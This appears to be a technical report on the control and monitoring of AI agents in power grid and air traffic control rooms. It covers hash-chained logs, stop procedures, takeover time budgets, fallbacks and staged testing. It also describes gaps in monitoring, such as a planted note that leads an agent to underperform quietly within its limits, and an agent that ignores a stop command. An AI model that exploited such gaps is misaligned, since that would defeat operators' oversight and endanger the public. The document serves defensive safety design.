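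The rules once required AEMO's predecessor to design the test so that, broadly, most flags would be justified, but the AEMC (2009) removed that standard. Such a target is hard to meet when real errors are rare, because the thresholds would have to be so high that the test missed many of those errors. A better target combines the number of alarms that staff can investigate properly in a day with the share of deliberately planted errors that the test detects.

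In a draft procedure for Western Australia, by contrast, AEMO (2023) explained that it checks the input data before each run, uses another source if a value is unsuitable, and does not run the program if it cannot replace an essential value. It could not think of a useful check to make afterwards that it would not already have made. This is a good argument for early checks, but it applies only to errors that are recognisable in the inputs. A false value can look normal by itself and still produce an absurd price, and only a test of the results will reveal the error.

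### Logs that reveal tampering

Agent conformance depends on the records, so an intruder who can alter them can hide an unauthorised order. The chained log in Rafy's prototype, mentioned earlier, makes such changes detectable. For each decision the software calculates

*h*ₜ = *H*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *r*ₜ)

where *r*ₜ is the new record, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the fingerprint of the previous entry, and *H* is a hash function, a calculation that gives a completely different result if even one character changes. Each record contains a fingerprint of the state of the grid, the proposed action, the decision and the reason for it.

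Suppose entry 17 records that the program refused an order, and an intruder changes "refused" to "allowed". The fingerprint of entry 17 will no longer match the one used to calculate entry 18, and anyone who repeats the calculation will find the discrepancy. Rafy tested this by changing one past decision, and verification failed, as it should. An unaltered chain of 4,000 records passed.

If the company copies the latest fingerprint to a separate machine every five minutes, as recommended earlier, an intruder can change only the last five minutes of entries without being detected. The monitor should repeat the calculation each time the company copies the fingerprint. If nobody checks the chain until after an accident, the intruder's orders may have gone unnoticed for months.

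A valid chain proves only that nobody has altered the entries since the last trusted copy. The release program may still have recorded false data, or failed to record an order that reached the station by another route. Comparing the log with the station's own list of orders, as described in the section on separation of duties, detects unrecorded orders.

### What monitoring cannot detect

An instruction can cause harm even when the agent was allowed to issue it and the recipient carried it out exactly, as happened with the switching order that overheated a line. The agent predicted 360 amperes on the second line, and the meter showed the same value. The order was of a permitted type, a dispatcher had approved it, and every step took place in the right sequence, which gives a process-mining fitness of 1. The log was intact. The line still tripped because the database listed the wrong rating.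 Both forms of monitoring compare events with a prediction or a rule, so neither can detect that the rule is based on a wrong number.

Checks made after an instruction is issued also cannot establish whether the agent is pursuing a proper goal. Rafy concedes that a check on physical consequences does not determine whether an operator's objective is legitimate. Suppose a planted note leads the agent to hold Station A 15 megawatts below the best level for three hours every evening. If replacement power costs an extra 100 pounds per megawatt-hour, the company loses 4,500 pounds a day, even though every order is within the limits and the station obeys them all. A cumulative sum might detect the change if it began suddenly, but not if the agent had behaved this way from its first day.

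Checking an agent's instructions against meter readings or rules cannot detect a failure to act. If a power line is heading for an overload and the agent proposes nothing, there is no instruction to check.

Control room operators therefore have to monitor the physical system directly, regardless of what the agent has ordered. A conductor temperature sensor would have shown the second line overheating before it tripped, without relying on the rating in the database. Conflict alerts for aircraft and frequency alarms on the grid serve a similar purpose, and most control rooms had them long before anyone proposed an agent. A company should keep those alarms on separate equipment and continue to staff them, even if the agent's own monitor has raised no alarms for a year.

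## Stopping the agent and taking over

Suppose an alarm at 14:10 shows that the agent has issued an order nobody approved. The dispatcher can stop the agent with one command, and no more of its orders will go out. But the power station that received the 40-megawatt order at 14:05 is still lowering its output, a crew is walking towards a disconnector, and another station has an order to change its output at 15:00. Because recipients keep carrying out the agent's instructions after it has stopped, someone has to deal with those instructions and then run the grid without the agent.

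### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost control of a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the stock exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US markets regulator, the SEC, describes the incident. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

A technician had copied new software to only seven of the program's eight servers. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a signal meant for the new software activated that old code. The old code no longer registered when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept sending more orders. Knight made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 trades a second.

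Senior staff at Knight saw large holdings build up as soon as the market opened, but the program kept trading while the technology team looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too. Knight had no procedure for halting the program, and the SEC concluded that Knight's staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

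Knight had warnings and limits. Its computers sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, which it would have reached in less than a second at the average rate shares accumulated that morning. Exceeding the limit did not stop the orders, and the monitoring screen did not show the limit.

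When the orders stopped, Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of mistaken share purchases and $3.15 billion of mistaken sales. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, and the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case. Stopping the program earlier would have limited the damage but not reversed the trades already made.

Control room staff will hesitate to stop an agent unless they have another way to do its work, because they cannot leave the grid or the aircraft unattended the way a stockbroker can stop trading for the day.

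### The stop procedure

The dispatcher blocks new instructions from the agent, lists the outstanding ones, decides what to do with each, tells the recipients who is in charge, and switches to a fallback. Finding the cause comes afterwards, and nobody should repair or reinstall the agent's software until the fallback is running.

#### Block new instructions

The stop command goes to the release program, which then refuses every proposal and cancels every unused approval. Because the agent has no credentials for the equipment, this works even if the agent has crashed or ignores the command. Any dispatcher should be able to stop the agent without anyone else's approval and explain later, but restarting it should take two people. If the dispatcher does not know what caused the problem, she should stop every type of instruction, since the same fault may affect them all.

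After the operator stops the agent, its latest plan should stay on her screen. She cannot trust the plan, but it may include an action that the grid needs in the next few minutes and that she must now order herself.

#### List the outstanding instructions

An instruction is outstanding as long as it affects what its recipient is doing or will do. The list includes instructions that are unacknowledged, in progress or waiting for a set time. It also includes completed instructions with a continuing effect, such as one that set a station to 160 megawatts, where it will stay until it receives a new instruction. The release program can produce the list, but the dispatcher should compare it with the recipients' own records in case an instruction was sent without going through the program.

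The list of instructions still in force can be long. If an agent issues 400 instructions a day and each stays in force for two hours on average, about 33 are in force at any moment (400 ÷ 24 × 2). Reviewing them at a minute each would take more than half an hour, so the software should sort them by how soon each could cause harm.

#### Cancel, replace or let run

The table continues the example of the 40-megawatt order, with some invented additions.

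| Outstanding instruction | State at 14:10 | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower a station from 200 to 160 megawatts | At 184 and falling | Let run | The overloaded line still carries 202 megawatts, 2 above its rating |
| Raise a second station by 40 megawatts to replace that power | Up by 16 | Let run | Cancelling only this order would leave the grid 24 megawatts short |
| Open a disconnector for a planned repair | The crew has not started | Cancel | The repair can wait |
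| Earth a line that a crew has already isolated | The crew is at work | Replace with the dispatcher's own order | The crew should not stop halfway, but she must check the remaining steps |
| Raise a third station to 210 megawatts at 15:00 | Waiting | Replace with "stay at 200 megawatts" | She needs time to find out whether the change is necessary |

Cancelling every order would be a mistake here, because the first station would stop at 184 megawatts and the line would remain overloaded. If the dispatcher sent the station back to 200, the line would return to 210. A faulty agent may still have issued some correct orders, so she has to use independent evidence to judge each one against the present state of the grid.

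Like any other instruction, a cancellation can be misheard or arrive too late. The dispatcher should have the crew read it back and ask what they have already done. In air traffic control, cancelling a clearance is rarely enough, because an aircraft cannot stop and wait. The controller has to replace the clearance or let the aircraft follow it.

#### Tell the recipients who is in charge

Each recipient needs to know that the agent has stopped, who has taken over and from what time, and what to do about any order already received from the agent. Recipients should reject any order from the agent that arrives after that time. Otherwise they may have to choose between two conflicting commands, as the Tupolev's crew did over Überlingen.

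One dispatcher who calls 12 recipients to announce a change of command, at 90 seconds per call, needs 18 minutes. Sending a message to all of them takes seconds, and software can list those who have not replied so that she calls only them. An attacker could fake this message, so recipients need to verify it as carefully as any order.

### Instructions that stay safe without the agent

The dispatcher has time for these steps only if the outstanding instructions keep the system safe in the meantime, even if something fails. Air traffic controllers call this ensuring separation, and Carvell and colleagues take this to mean that aircraft stay apart whatever the weather or the pilots' reaction times.

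In the earlier example, the controller cleared BAW123 to 34,000 feet, safely below AEU666 at 35,000. An agent might instead clear it to 37,000 feet and plan to halt the climb at 34,000 if AEU666 is still in the way. This could save fuel, but if someone stops the agent after one minute, before it gives the second instruction, BAW123 will climb into AEU666's path. Designers cannot assume that agents avoid such plans, since instructors found several cases in which Project Bluebird's agents kept aircraft apart without ensuring separation.

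A fail-safe instruction is safe only for a limited time. BAW123 will eventually reach another sector with other traffic at 34,000 feet. On the grid, the 40-megawatt order leaves the second line at 170 megawatts, 10 below its rating. If the flow then grows by half a megawatt a minute, the line reaches its rating after 20 minutes.

The release program should calculate this time for every instruction and show it in the list of outstanding instructions. If the time is shorter than people need to take over, the program should refuse the instruction or refer it to a person.

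### The takeover time budget

Suppose two aircraft are level at 35,000 feet, 45 nautical miles apart, and approaching each other head-on at a combined 900 knots. The agent planned to send one of them lower but failed before issuing the clearance. At 900 knots the gap shrinks by a quarter of a mile each second, so the aircraft lose their 5-mile separation after

(45 − 5) ÷ 0.25 = 160 seconds

In that time, a controller has to notice the failure, understand the traffic and give an instruction, and the aircraft has to descend 1,000 feet. The descent takes 40 seconds at 1,500 feet a minute, and the table includes another 15 or 20 seconds for the crew to begin it. All the times are illustrative.

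| Step | Prompt takeover, seconds | Slow takeover, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm sounds and she notices it | 15 | 30 |
| She understands the traffic and chooses a remedy | 40 | 80 |
| She gives the clearance and hears the readback | 15 | 25 |
| The aircraft descends 1,000 feet | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 125 | 195 |
| Left from 160 seconds | 35 | −35 |

In the slow takeover, the aircraft pass each other after 180 seconds, with the descending one 625 feet below the other, which is less than the required separation.

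If the budget is negative, the organisation cannot rely on human takeover and needs another safeguard, such as fail-safe instructions, wider spacing or an automatic backup. It can also require the agent to resolve conflicts earlier. For a takeover to work, the aircraft must be at least 36 miles apart when the agent fails if the takeover is prompt, and at least 54 miles apart if it is slow. If the agent leaves conflicts unresolved at shorter distances, a human may take over too late to resolve them.

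The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a report by an American expert panel, warns that using median response times can lead to very different conclusions from using worst-case ones. If the median takeover time is 125 seconds, half of all takeovers will take longer. It is safer to plan for the time within which 99 of 100 practised takeovers finish.

A time budget for one conflict is also a poor guide to a busy sector. Suppose a second pair of aircraft is in the same situation, and the controller deals with it after the first. She needs another 55 seconds to understand that conflict and give a clearance. Even though she was prompt both times, the descending aircraft in the second pair finishes its descent after 180 seconds, which is 20 seconds too late.

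### How well people take over

Automation can reduce this margin in two ways, according to the National Research Council. It lets more aircraft into the same airspace, which leaves less time to respond to a failure, and it can slow controllers' responses because they are less aware of the traffic and out of practice. The panel presented this as a plausible model, without measured times.

#### Regaining an understanding of the traffic

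Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, measured part of the delay. They had 204 students control simulated air traffic with software that handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the other six without warning. For half of the students, the software resolved conflicts by itself. For the rest, it only highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same level and left the decision to them.

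The students whose software resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer than the other group to resolve the ones the software missed. Two aircraft closing at 900 knots come 3 miles nearer in that time, and the delay would cut the 35 seconds left in the prompt takeover to 23. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of missed conflicts they resolved.

The participants were not controllers. They also never had to take over the whole sector, because their software kept working after each miss. Still, the result agrees in direction with an earlier meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that more automation improves routine performance but makes people worse at taking over when it fails.

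The odds that a participant would resolve a missed conflict also fell by a factor of 1.75 for each point her workload rose above her own average on a ten-point scale. A controller who suddenly has to run a full sector will probably have a much higher workload than usual, so tests of single missed conflicts may make takeover look easier than it is.

Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022), in *Situation Awareness Prompts*, tested a full takeover. Eight staff members and students in Delft supervised automated air traffic for 7 or 29 minutes, while software regularly gave them yes-or-no questions about the traffic. Then an alarm sounded, the automation switched off, and they had to control about 12 aircraft by hand, with four conflicts developing.

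Asking participants to predict what would happen next led to a smaller jump in workload at the takeover than asking simpler questions, but it did not clearly improve safety. The experiment had only eight participants, none of them professional controllers, so it only justifies further testing. Such questions are easy to add, but an organisation should not shorten its assumed takeover time because it uses them.

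Experiencing one failure may not prepare people for the next. A researcher told General Aviation News (2009) that she had expected controllers to be more cautious after their automation failed once. But in a second scenario, the groups with more automation were still less aware of the traffic and slower to detect the failure.

Research on partly automated cars shows that a clear alarm and a few extra seconds can help people take over. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review of experiments, reports that 75 per cent of participants in one study could not keep the car in its lane when the automation switched off without warning. In another, drivers detected 49 per cent of hazards when they had 6 seconds to take over and 29 per cent when they had 3. These figures should not be used to set a controller's time budget, because steering a car is very different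 from directing aircraft. But the review also found that explicit requests to take over work better than general warnings to watch for hazards. An alarm in a control room should therefore include the words "Agent stopped, you have control" and name the most urgent conflict.

#### Losing the skill

In 1998, the National Research Council had little doubt that people lose manual skills they no longer use, but it wrote that the size of the loss among air traffic controllers was "not well-known". It also wrote that controllers whose software predicts flight paths may become worse at predicting them unaided but better at solving conflicts, because they have better information. They lose that benefit if the prediction software fails together with the agent.

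European plans could make the problem harder. The SESAR Joint Undertaking expects automation to let controllers cover a wider area and qualify by their ability to operate the system instead of their knowledge of particular sectors. This would make staffing more flexible, but a controller might have to take over a sector whose traffic patterns she hardly knows. The time budget should use results from the least familiar sector she may have to run.

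One proposed remedy would give people more of the work when their attention drops. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a system that estimates a controller's vigilance from her brain activity and eye movements and adjusts the automation accordingly. Griffiths and colleagues mention doubts about whether such measurements are reliable. Scheduled periods of manual work need no special equipment and also maintain people's manual skills.

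### Choosing a fallback

A control room can fall back on people, on a simpler machine, or on keeping things as they are.

| Fallback | Where it works | Staff and practice it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control at lower capacity | Wherever people can take over within the time budget | Enough qualified people on duty, regular manual work, and an agreement with neighbours to reduce traffic |
| A simpler certified controller | Where engineers have specified and verified a basic way to run the system | Engineers to maintain it, regular switchover tests, and operators who know its limits |
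| Holding the present state | Where the system stays safe for a while without changes | People who can take over before the holding time runs out |

#### Manual control

An agent may handle more traffic than people can, so the people who take over start with too much work. Suppose it controls 18 aircraft in a sector where a human controller can safely handle 12, and each aircraft takes 12 minutes to cross. If neighbouring sectors immediately stop sending traffic, the number of aircraft falls by 1.5 a minute and reaches 12 after 4 minutes. If the neighbours need 3 minutes to react, it takes 7 minutes.

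During those 7 minutes the controller has more aircraft than she can handle. The agent's clearances must therefore keep the traffic safe for at least that long, or the organisation must bring in a second controller or limit the agent to fewer aircraft. If the organisation reduces its staff because the agent does most of the work, it must also lower the number of aircraft the agent may handle.

Keeping people in practice also takes time. If a grid company wants each of 30 dispatchers to run a desk without the agent for four hours a month, that adds up to 120 hours, a sixth of a 30-day month. A simulator can replace some of this practice, especially for rare emergencies.

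#### A simpler controller

A simple, verified controller like the one in Sha's Simplex architecture can take over faster than a person, which makes it the natural choice when a person would need more time than is available. Relying on one also limits the agent, which must not create a situation the backup can't handle. For example, if the backup can manage only 12 aircraft, the agent may not accept 18.

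On the grid, automatic frequency control and the last schedule a person approved could serve as a basic controller for a short time. Air traffic control has no equivalent. Collision-avoidance equipment can prevent two aircraft from colliding, but it does not manage the traffic in a sector.

#### Holding the present state

A dispatcher can postpone all switching and tell every station to stay at its present output. How long this works depends on how quickly demand changes. If demand rises by 300 megawatts an hour and automatic reserves can supply 100 megawatts, she has 20 minutes before she must give new orders. At three in the morning, when demand hardly changes, the same reserves might last for hours.

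Most trains can stop and wait, preferably outside a tunnel. Aircraft can circle in holding patterns, but their fuel is limited. A controller also has to put them in those patterns and keep them apart, so holding aircraft is a form of manual control.

#### When the fallback fails with the agent

A single event can disable both the agent and its fallback. The National Research Council mentions a construction worker who cut the power supply to New York's approach control centre with a digger, an event it doubts any analyst would have predicted. A backup controller on the same power supply would have failed too. The fallback therefore needs its own power, communications and measurements. The dispatcher also needs a printed list of telephone numbers and a recent copy of the outstanding instructions on a separate machine.

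## Testing the arrangement and widening the agent's authority

A company that has separately tested its agent, its pre-issue check and the dispatchers who approve proposals still doesn't know how often an unsafe order will reach a power station. Suppose 1 proposal in 500 is unsafe, the check misses 3 per cent of those, and the dispatchers missed 20 per cent of unsafe proposals when tested separately. Multiplying the three figures gives about one unsafe order per 83,000 proposals. But the unsafe proposals that get past the check are usually the hardest to recognise. In Anthropic's experiment, people stopped only 5 per cent of the dangerous commands that the automatic classifier had missed. If the dispatchers also stopped only 5 per cent, about one proposal in 17,500 would become an unsafe order.

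The organisation therefore has to test the agent, check, approver, recipient and monitor together, with the screens, staffing and deadlines they will have in service. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, a paper on Project Bluebird's simulator, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) raise the similar problem that an agent and a simulator may interact in ways nobody could predict from testing each alone.

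### Five stages of authority

The table sets out a gradual way to give an agent authority. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Stage | What happens to the agent's instructions | Evidence needed to move up | What forces a step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | They go to simulated equipment | Satisfactory grades in every competency on hidden exercises, and no failed safeguard test | Not applicable |
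| Shadow mode | Software logs them beside the human decisions | 30,000 instructions on live data, none of them unsafe | A serious fault that the simulator should have revealed |
| Approval of every instruction | They go out if a person consents | Three months without an unsafe order, and approvers who catch as many planted faults as the safety case assumes | An unsafe order gets past both the check and the approver |
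| Limited authority | A few low-severity types go out without approval | 30,000 more instructions of those types, none unsafe, and every takeover drill within its time budget | The agent exceeds its limits, or a drill exceeds its budget |
| Wider authority | More types go out without approval, or the same types in more conditions | A new grading of each entry before it expires | Conditions leave the tested range, or the vendor changes the model |

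Each instruction type moves through the stages separately, so an agent can have limited authority over 5-megawatt changes while its switching orders are still in shadow mode. If an instruction type has to move back, it should return to the earliest stage whose evidence is now in doubt. After a change of model, that stage is simulation, because all the evidence about the agent's behaviour came from the old model.

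The company should widen the agent's authority one change at a time. If the company doubles the permitted range and adds night operation in the same week, and unsafe proposals then increase, it cannot tell which change was responsible.

It should also write down the criteria for each stage before it sees any results. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* is a case study of an imagined trial in London airspace. An oversight board defines the entry and exit criteria, but the case study notes that no such trial has taken place to guide it. A controller issues every clearance, and a dedicated safety officer watches. The case study does not say who may halt the trial or on what grounds. Any controller should be able to halt it, and only the board should be able to restart it.

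Licensing rules can limit how much of the time the agent controls traffic in the last stage. British controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified, according to *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026). If 30 controllers share one position that is open 18 hours a day, a 30-day month provides 540 hours of controlling, and they need 420 of them. If supervising an agent does not count towards their 14 hours, the agent can control traffic for at most 120 hours a month, or 22 per cent of the time.

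### Project Bluebird's examination of AI agents

The best published evidence for the simulation stage comes from Project Bluebird, which gave AI agents a version of the examination that British trainee controllers take. Carvell and colleagues adapted the examination from NATS's five-month basic course, which follows UK regulatory requirements. Trainees practise on about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. The agents could practise freely on the same exercises, but the examination exercises stayed hidden.

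Each agent controlled traffic in three hidden 30-minute exercises. An instructor watched each run, wrote a report and graded every competency on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then considered the reports together and judged each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. An isolated small error rarely fails a candidate, but a pattern of errors can. A candidate must be satisfactory in every area to pass.

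Because these grades depend on judgement, the researchers tested whether instructors agree. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 scenarios, some controlled by human trainees and some by agents. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Three instructors who ranked four runs as ABCD, ACBD and BADC would also have a W of 0.64. This is clearly better than chance, and the instructors graded agents as consistently as they graded humans. However, the agreement is too loose for a company to promote an agent on one instructor's opinion.

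#### The results

| Agent and date | Competencies passed | Competencies failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Coordination means delivering each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed level. Falcon, the optimising agent, did this well because its designers made the agreed level a condition of every plan. Hawk, the rules-based agent, missed three exit levels in January, one of them badly enough to involve two other sectors. Its developers then changed its rules to give exit levels more priority and to detect conflicts earlier. In August, every aircraft left at the agreed level.

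Richard Cannon of NATS explains in CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI* that, in the first round, the team had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that the agent could keep up in real time. The agent then struggled with long-term planning, which contributed to its failure. Cannon attributes this to a lack of processing power rather than to the agent's method. He may be right, but only another examination could confirm it, and a control room needs an agent that can plan well within its real deadlines.

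Detailed feedback helps developers but also reveals what is in a hidden exercise. The college has 12 versions of the assessment, according to Keane and colleagues, so an agent can take a new version after each revision.

#### Why agents that kept aircraft apart failed on safety

The assessors recorded no loss of separation in their comments on either agent. The agents failed because they did not ensure separation, which requires fail-safe clearances. Falcon did not meet this requirement in several scenarios. For Hawk, the assessors listed six such failures and one unsafe clearance, for which Hawk apparently gave the necessary headings only afterwards.

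Counting only losses of separation would probably have missed the problem. Suppose a clearance of this kind leads to a loss of separation one time in 50, when a pilot is slow or the wind is unusual. An agent that issues six of them has an 89 per cent chance of causing no loss. Instructors who judge the method as well as the outcome can learn much more from 90 minutes of traffic.

Software can do part of this work. Keane and colleagues describe a measure that tests whether aircraft would stay apart without further intervention, using predicted flight paths with wide margins for uncertainty. A grid company could similarly count the agent's orders that keep a line within its rating only if the agent sends another in time.

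Later evidence is no more encouraging. In a study by Procter and colleagues (2026), controllers who watched Hawk and Falcon often judged that both agents fell short of good controlling. One controller said they became increasingly negative about an agent when they saw it repeat a mistake. The sessions produced no new examination grades.

#### What the examination left out

The examination covered four of the course's six competencies. It omitted human factors, such as resilience after a mistake. It also omitted communication, because the agents sent their clearances to the simulator as data, so a pass would not show that an agent can answer a pilot's question or notice a wrong readback. The agents also never had to negotiate with a neighbouring sector, because the exercises fixed all agreements in advance.

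*ASTRA* (2026) describes a training simulator with software pilots. The simulator's software scores each radio instruction a trainee gives, with the most weight on safety and correctness. A company could test a speaking agent's communication in the same way, provided that instructors confirm the scores on a sample of recordings.

The agents also worked without a pre-issue check, an approver or a human recipient. The examination tested one part of the arrangement, and the other parts need their own tests.

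### Validating the simulator

An agent may pass only because the simulator is easier than reality. For the Medway exercises, Carvell and colleagues took clearances that trainees had given on the college's simulator, entered them into Project Bluebird's simulator, and compared the resulting flight paths. Instructors suggested that differences of up to 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically were unlikely to create or remove a conflict. In the three examination exercises, 100, 97.9 and 92.1 per cent of aircraft stayed within those limits, and the team checked the others by hand.

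This comparison shows that one simulator reproduces another, not that either reproduces real traffic. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator of the real airspace over London that draws on records of more than 20 million flights. Aircraft of the same type climb and descend differently from one run to the next. The agent sees a wind forecast, but a hidden "true" wind moves the aircraft. Simulated pilots respond after a delay, and the tester can have them misunderstand a clearance. Without this variation, an agent could learn the exact flight paths in the simulator and do badly with real aircraft.

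Keane and colleagues compared real and simulated descents of the Boeing 737-800. The simulated descent times would have to shift by about 32 seconds on average to match the real ones. The researchers have not set a pass mark for this figure and do not yet claim that the simulator is accurate enough for its intended uses. They trained the flight model on data from July to September 2019, so winter traffic needs a separate comparison. Pepper and colleagues leave rare events such as radio failures to future work.

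Errors in historical records can also make a simulation inaccurate. Keane and colleagues give the example of a "descend when ready" clearance that a system logs as "descend now", so the simulated aircraft would start descending too early. They correct such entries by using radar data to measure how long the real pilot waited.

NATS (2026) reports that it used BLADE, a platform based on Project Bluebird's work, to help assess applicants for controller training in autumn 2025. This suggests NATS has some confidence in the technology, but it is not evidence that the simulator is accurate enough to qualify an agent.

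A grid company can validate its network twin by replaying last year's orders and comparing the predicted flows with the measured ones. The instructors' horizontal limit was half the required separation, and a similar rule could apply to the grid. The 40-megawatt order leaves the second line 10 megawatts below its rating, so the twin's error on that line should be no more than half that margin, or 5 megawatts.

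### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the agent works from live data and produces instructions that nobody issues. The partners in Project Bluebird planned such a trial for 2026. In the design Karp and Iannotta described in *Aerospace America*, flight data leave the control centre through a one-way connection, the agent instructs simulated aircraft, and researchers compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty. The project has since gained access to the live data, according to Keane and colleagues, but the partners do not appear to have published results. NATS's *Project Bluebird* presents the agents as possible future advisers to controllers, so even a good result need not lead to autonomous control.

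Comparison becomes difficult when the agent and the controller disagree, because if the agent turns an aircraft left and the controller turns it right, the real flight no longer shows what the agent's clearance would have done. The software can return to the real positions after every decision, but then the agent never faces the consequences of its choices. Project Bluebird's design instead continues with simulated aircraft, which tests the whole plan but relies on the simulator's predictions. Aircraft outside the agent's sector follow their real paths, so neighbouring controllers never react to what the agent does. A company should run both kinds of comparison, because each covers a weakness of the other.

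Someone also has to decide whether the agent or the dispatcher was right when they differ. Suppose an agent produces 400 instructions a day and differs from the dispatchers on 30 per cent of them. At 3 minutes each, reviewing all 120 differences takes 6 hours. A company could instead review every difference where the twin predicts a broken limit, plus a random tenth of the remaining differences. Reviewers should not know which instruction came from the agent. They should also review some cases in which the agent and the dispatcher agreed, because both may have relied on the same wrong line rating.

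Live data can be late or unlike anything in the tests. Keane and colleagues propose a warning when data become too old, and another when conditions leave the range in which the simulator's predictions are reliable. An agent in service could hand back control when either warning is triggered. Testers can use shadow mode to find out how often that would happen.

Staff can also use this stage to learn where the agent is weak. Procter and Rouncefield observed that controllers know from experience and colleagues which unusual cases require them to double-check a tool. Controllers also work more cautiously beside a newly qualified colleague. Dispatchers who have watched an agent for a few months should be better prepared to approve its proposals.

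### How many instructions a test needs

If each instruction has a probability *p* of being unsafe and instructions are independent, the chance that *n* instructions include no unsafe one is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an agent's true rate of unsafe instructions, *p*, is 1 in 10,000, the chance that it issues 30,000 instructions (*n*) without an unsafe one is about 5 per cent. A test of 30,000 instructions with no unsafe ones therefore gives 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000. For any large *n*, a test without failures gives 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*.

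At 40 instructions an hour, the test takes 750 hours, or 31 days of continuous operation. If it reveals an unsafe instruction, the company needs more evidence to support the same claim.

| Unsafe instructions found | Instructions needed | Days at 40 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 31 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 49 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 66 |

The company should choose one row before the test starts. If it keeps extending the test until the numbers look good, it has less than 95 per cent confidence in the result.

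An agent has to be much better than the target to pass reliably. If its true rate is 1 unsafe instruction in 30,000, it still has a 63 per cent chance of issuing at least one during the 31 days. The target is also fairly lenient. At 40 instructions an hour, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means an unsafe instruction about every ten days, before any check stops it. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1 in a million would require about 3 million instructions, which would take more than eight years. Project Bluebird's simulator can run up to 200 times faster than real time and could finish in 16 days, but the result would apply only to traffic that behaves as the simulator predicts.

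Three 30-minute exercises provide little evidence about rare errors. At 40 instructions an hour they contain 60 instructions, so by the same calculation a flawless run would show only that the error rate is likely below about 5 per cent. Long tests are better for estimating error rates, though examinations are still useful for finding bad technique.

Operation Blue Skies, a British trial launched in August 2026, shows how to limit the risk of a live test that is too small to measure that risk. Controllers will redirect some flights over the northeastern Atlantic away from areas where Google's AI forecasts contrails, the condensation trails that trap heat. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The UK and Google are testing changes to flight paths* (2026), they will change altitudes by at most 2,000 feet, on 20 to 40 days in each of two winters, when traffic is lighter. Of about 10,000 flights,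 1 to 5 per cent will deviate, which Google's technical lead considers enough to detect a reduction in contrails. But even 500 deviations without an incident would only support an incident rate below 1 in 167, so the trial's safety depends on the controllers and their normal procedures.

#### What weakens the evidence

Instructions often succeed or fail together. If a misread weather report affects 20 instructions in a row, those 20 count as one test of the agent. With batches of 20 that are either all safe or all unsafe, 30,000 instructions are only 1,500 independent tests and support a claim that the rate of unsafe instructions is below 1 in 500.

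Reviewers may also miss unsafe instructions. If they recognise only half of them, finding none in 30,000 instructions supports the conclusion that fewer than 1 in 5,000 are unsafe.

Changing the model makes the old count unreliable. An agent that issues 400 instructions a day needs 75 days to reach 30,000. If the vendor replaces the model every 90 days, the company has only 15 days to use its evidence before it must start again. It should therefore negotiate the right to keep a tested version for a year or more. When it updates, it can run both versions on the same recorded situations and focus its review on the instructions that differ. This comparison can find new faults quickly, but it does not replace testing on live data, because the new version may respond differently to situations outside the recordings.

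The test may also include too few instructions from particular conditions. If storms occurred during 2 per cent of the test, only about 600 of the 30,000 instructions were issued in storms, which is enough to support only an error rate below 1 in 200 in storms. The authority limits should then require approval during storms, even if the agent has a clean record overall.

### Testing the safeguards

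A month of normal operation does not show that a safeguard works if nothing triggered it, so testers have to create the faults it is meant to handle.

| Test | How to run it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Planted fault | Insert a proposal based on an outdated line rating | The check or the approver refuses it, and the release program blocks it in any case |
| Corrupted input | Freeze one measurement at its last value | The monitor reports missing data, and orders that depend on it wait for a person |
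| Absent approver | Leave the 40-megawatt proposal unanswered | An alarm reaches a second dispatcher before 14:09, and the proposal expires at the deadline |
| Lost data link | Cut the link after an order leaves but before the station acknowledges it | The release program marks the order as unconfirmed, and a dispatcher telephones the station |
| Misheard order | Have the recipient read back 150 megawatts instead of 160 | The release program detects the difference, and the recipient corrects the setting |
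| Stopped agent | Stop the agent without warning the shift | Staff take over within the time budget and deal with every outstanding instruction |

The lost link is easy to mishandle because the control room cannot tell whether the station received the order. Assuming the order failed and telling another station to make the same change could cause the change to happen twice. The absent-approver test also needs a version for instructions that go out unless someone vetoes them.

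Testers should begin in the simulator. They can later send harmless orders over the real links, such as telling a station to stay at its current output. Takeover drills should also start in a simulator, and should move to the live system only with extra staff ready to step in.

One successful test is weak evidence that a safeguard works reliably. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it works at least 95 per cent of the time, testers need 59 successes without a failure. Software can run that many tests of a stop command overnight, but takeover drills need people. Twelve monthly drills, all successful, show only that the failure rate is below 22 per cent, at the same level of confidence. The company should therefore leave a generous margin in the takeover time budget, and record how long each drill took as well as whether it succeeded.

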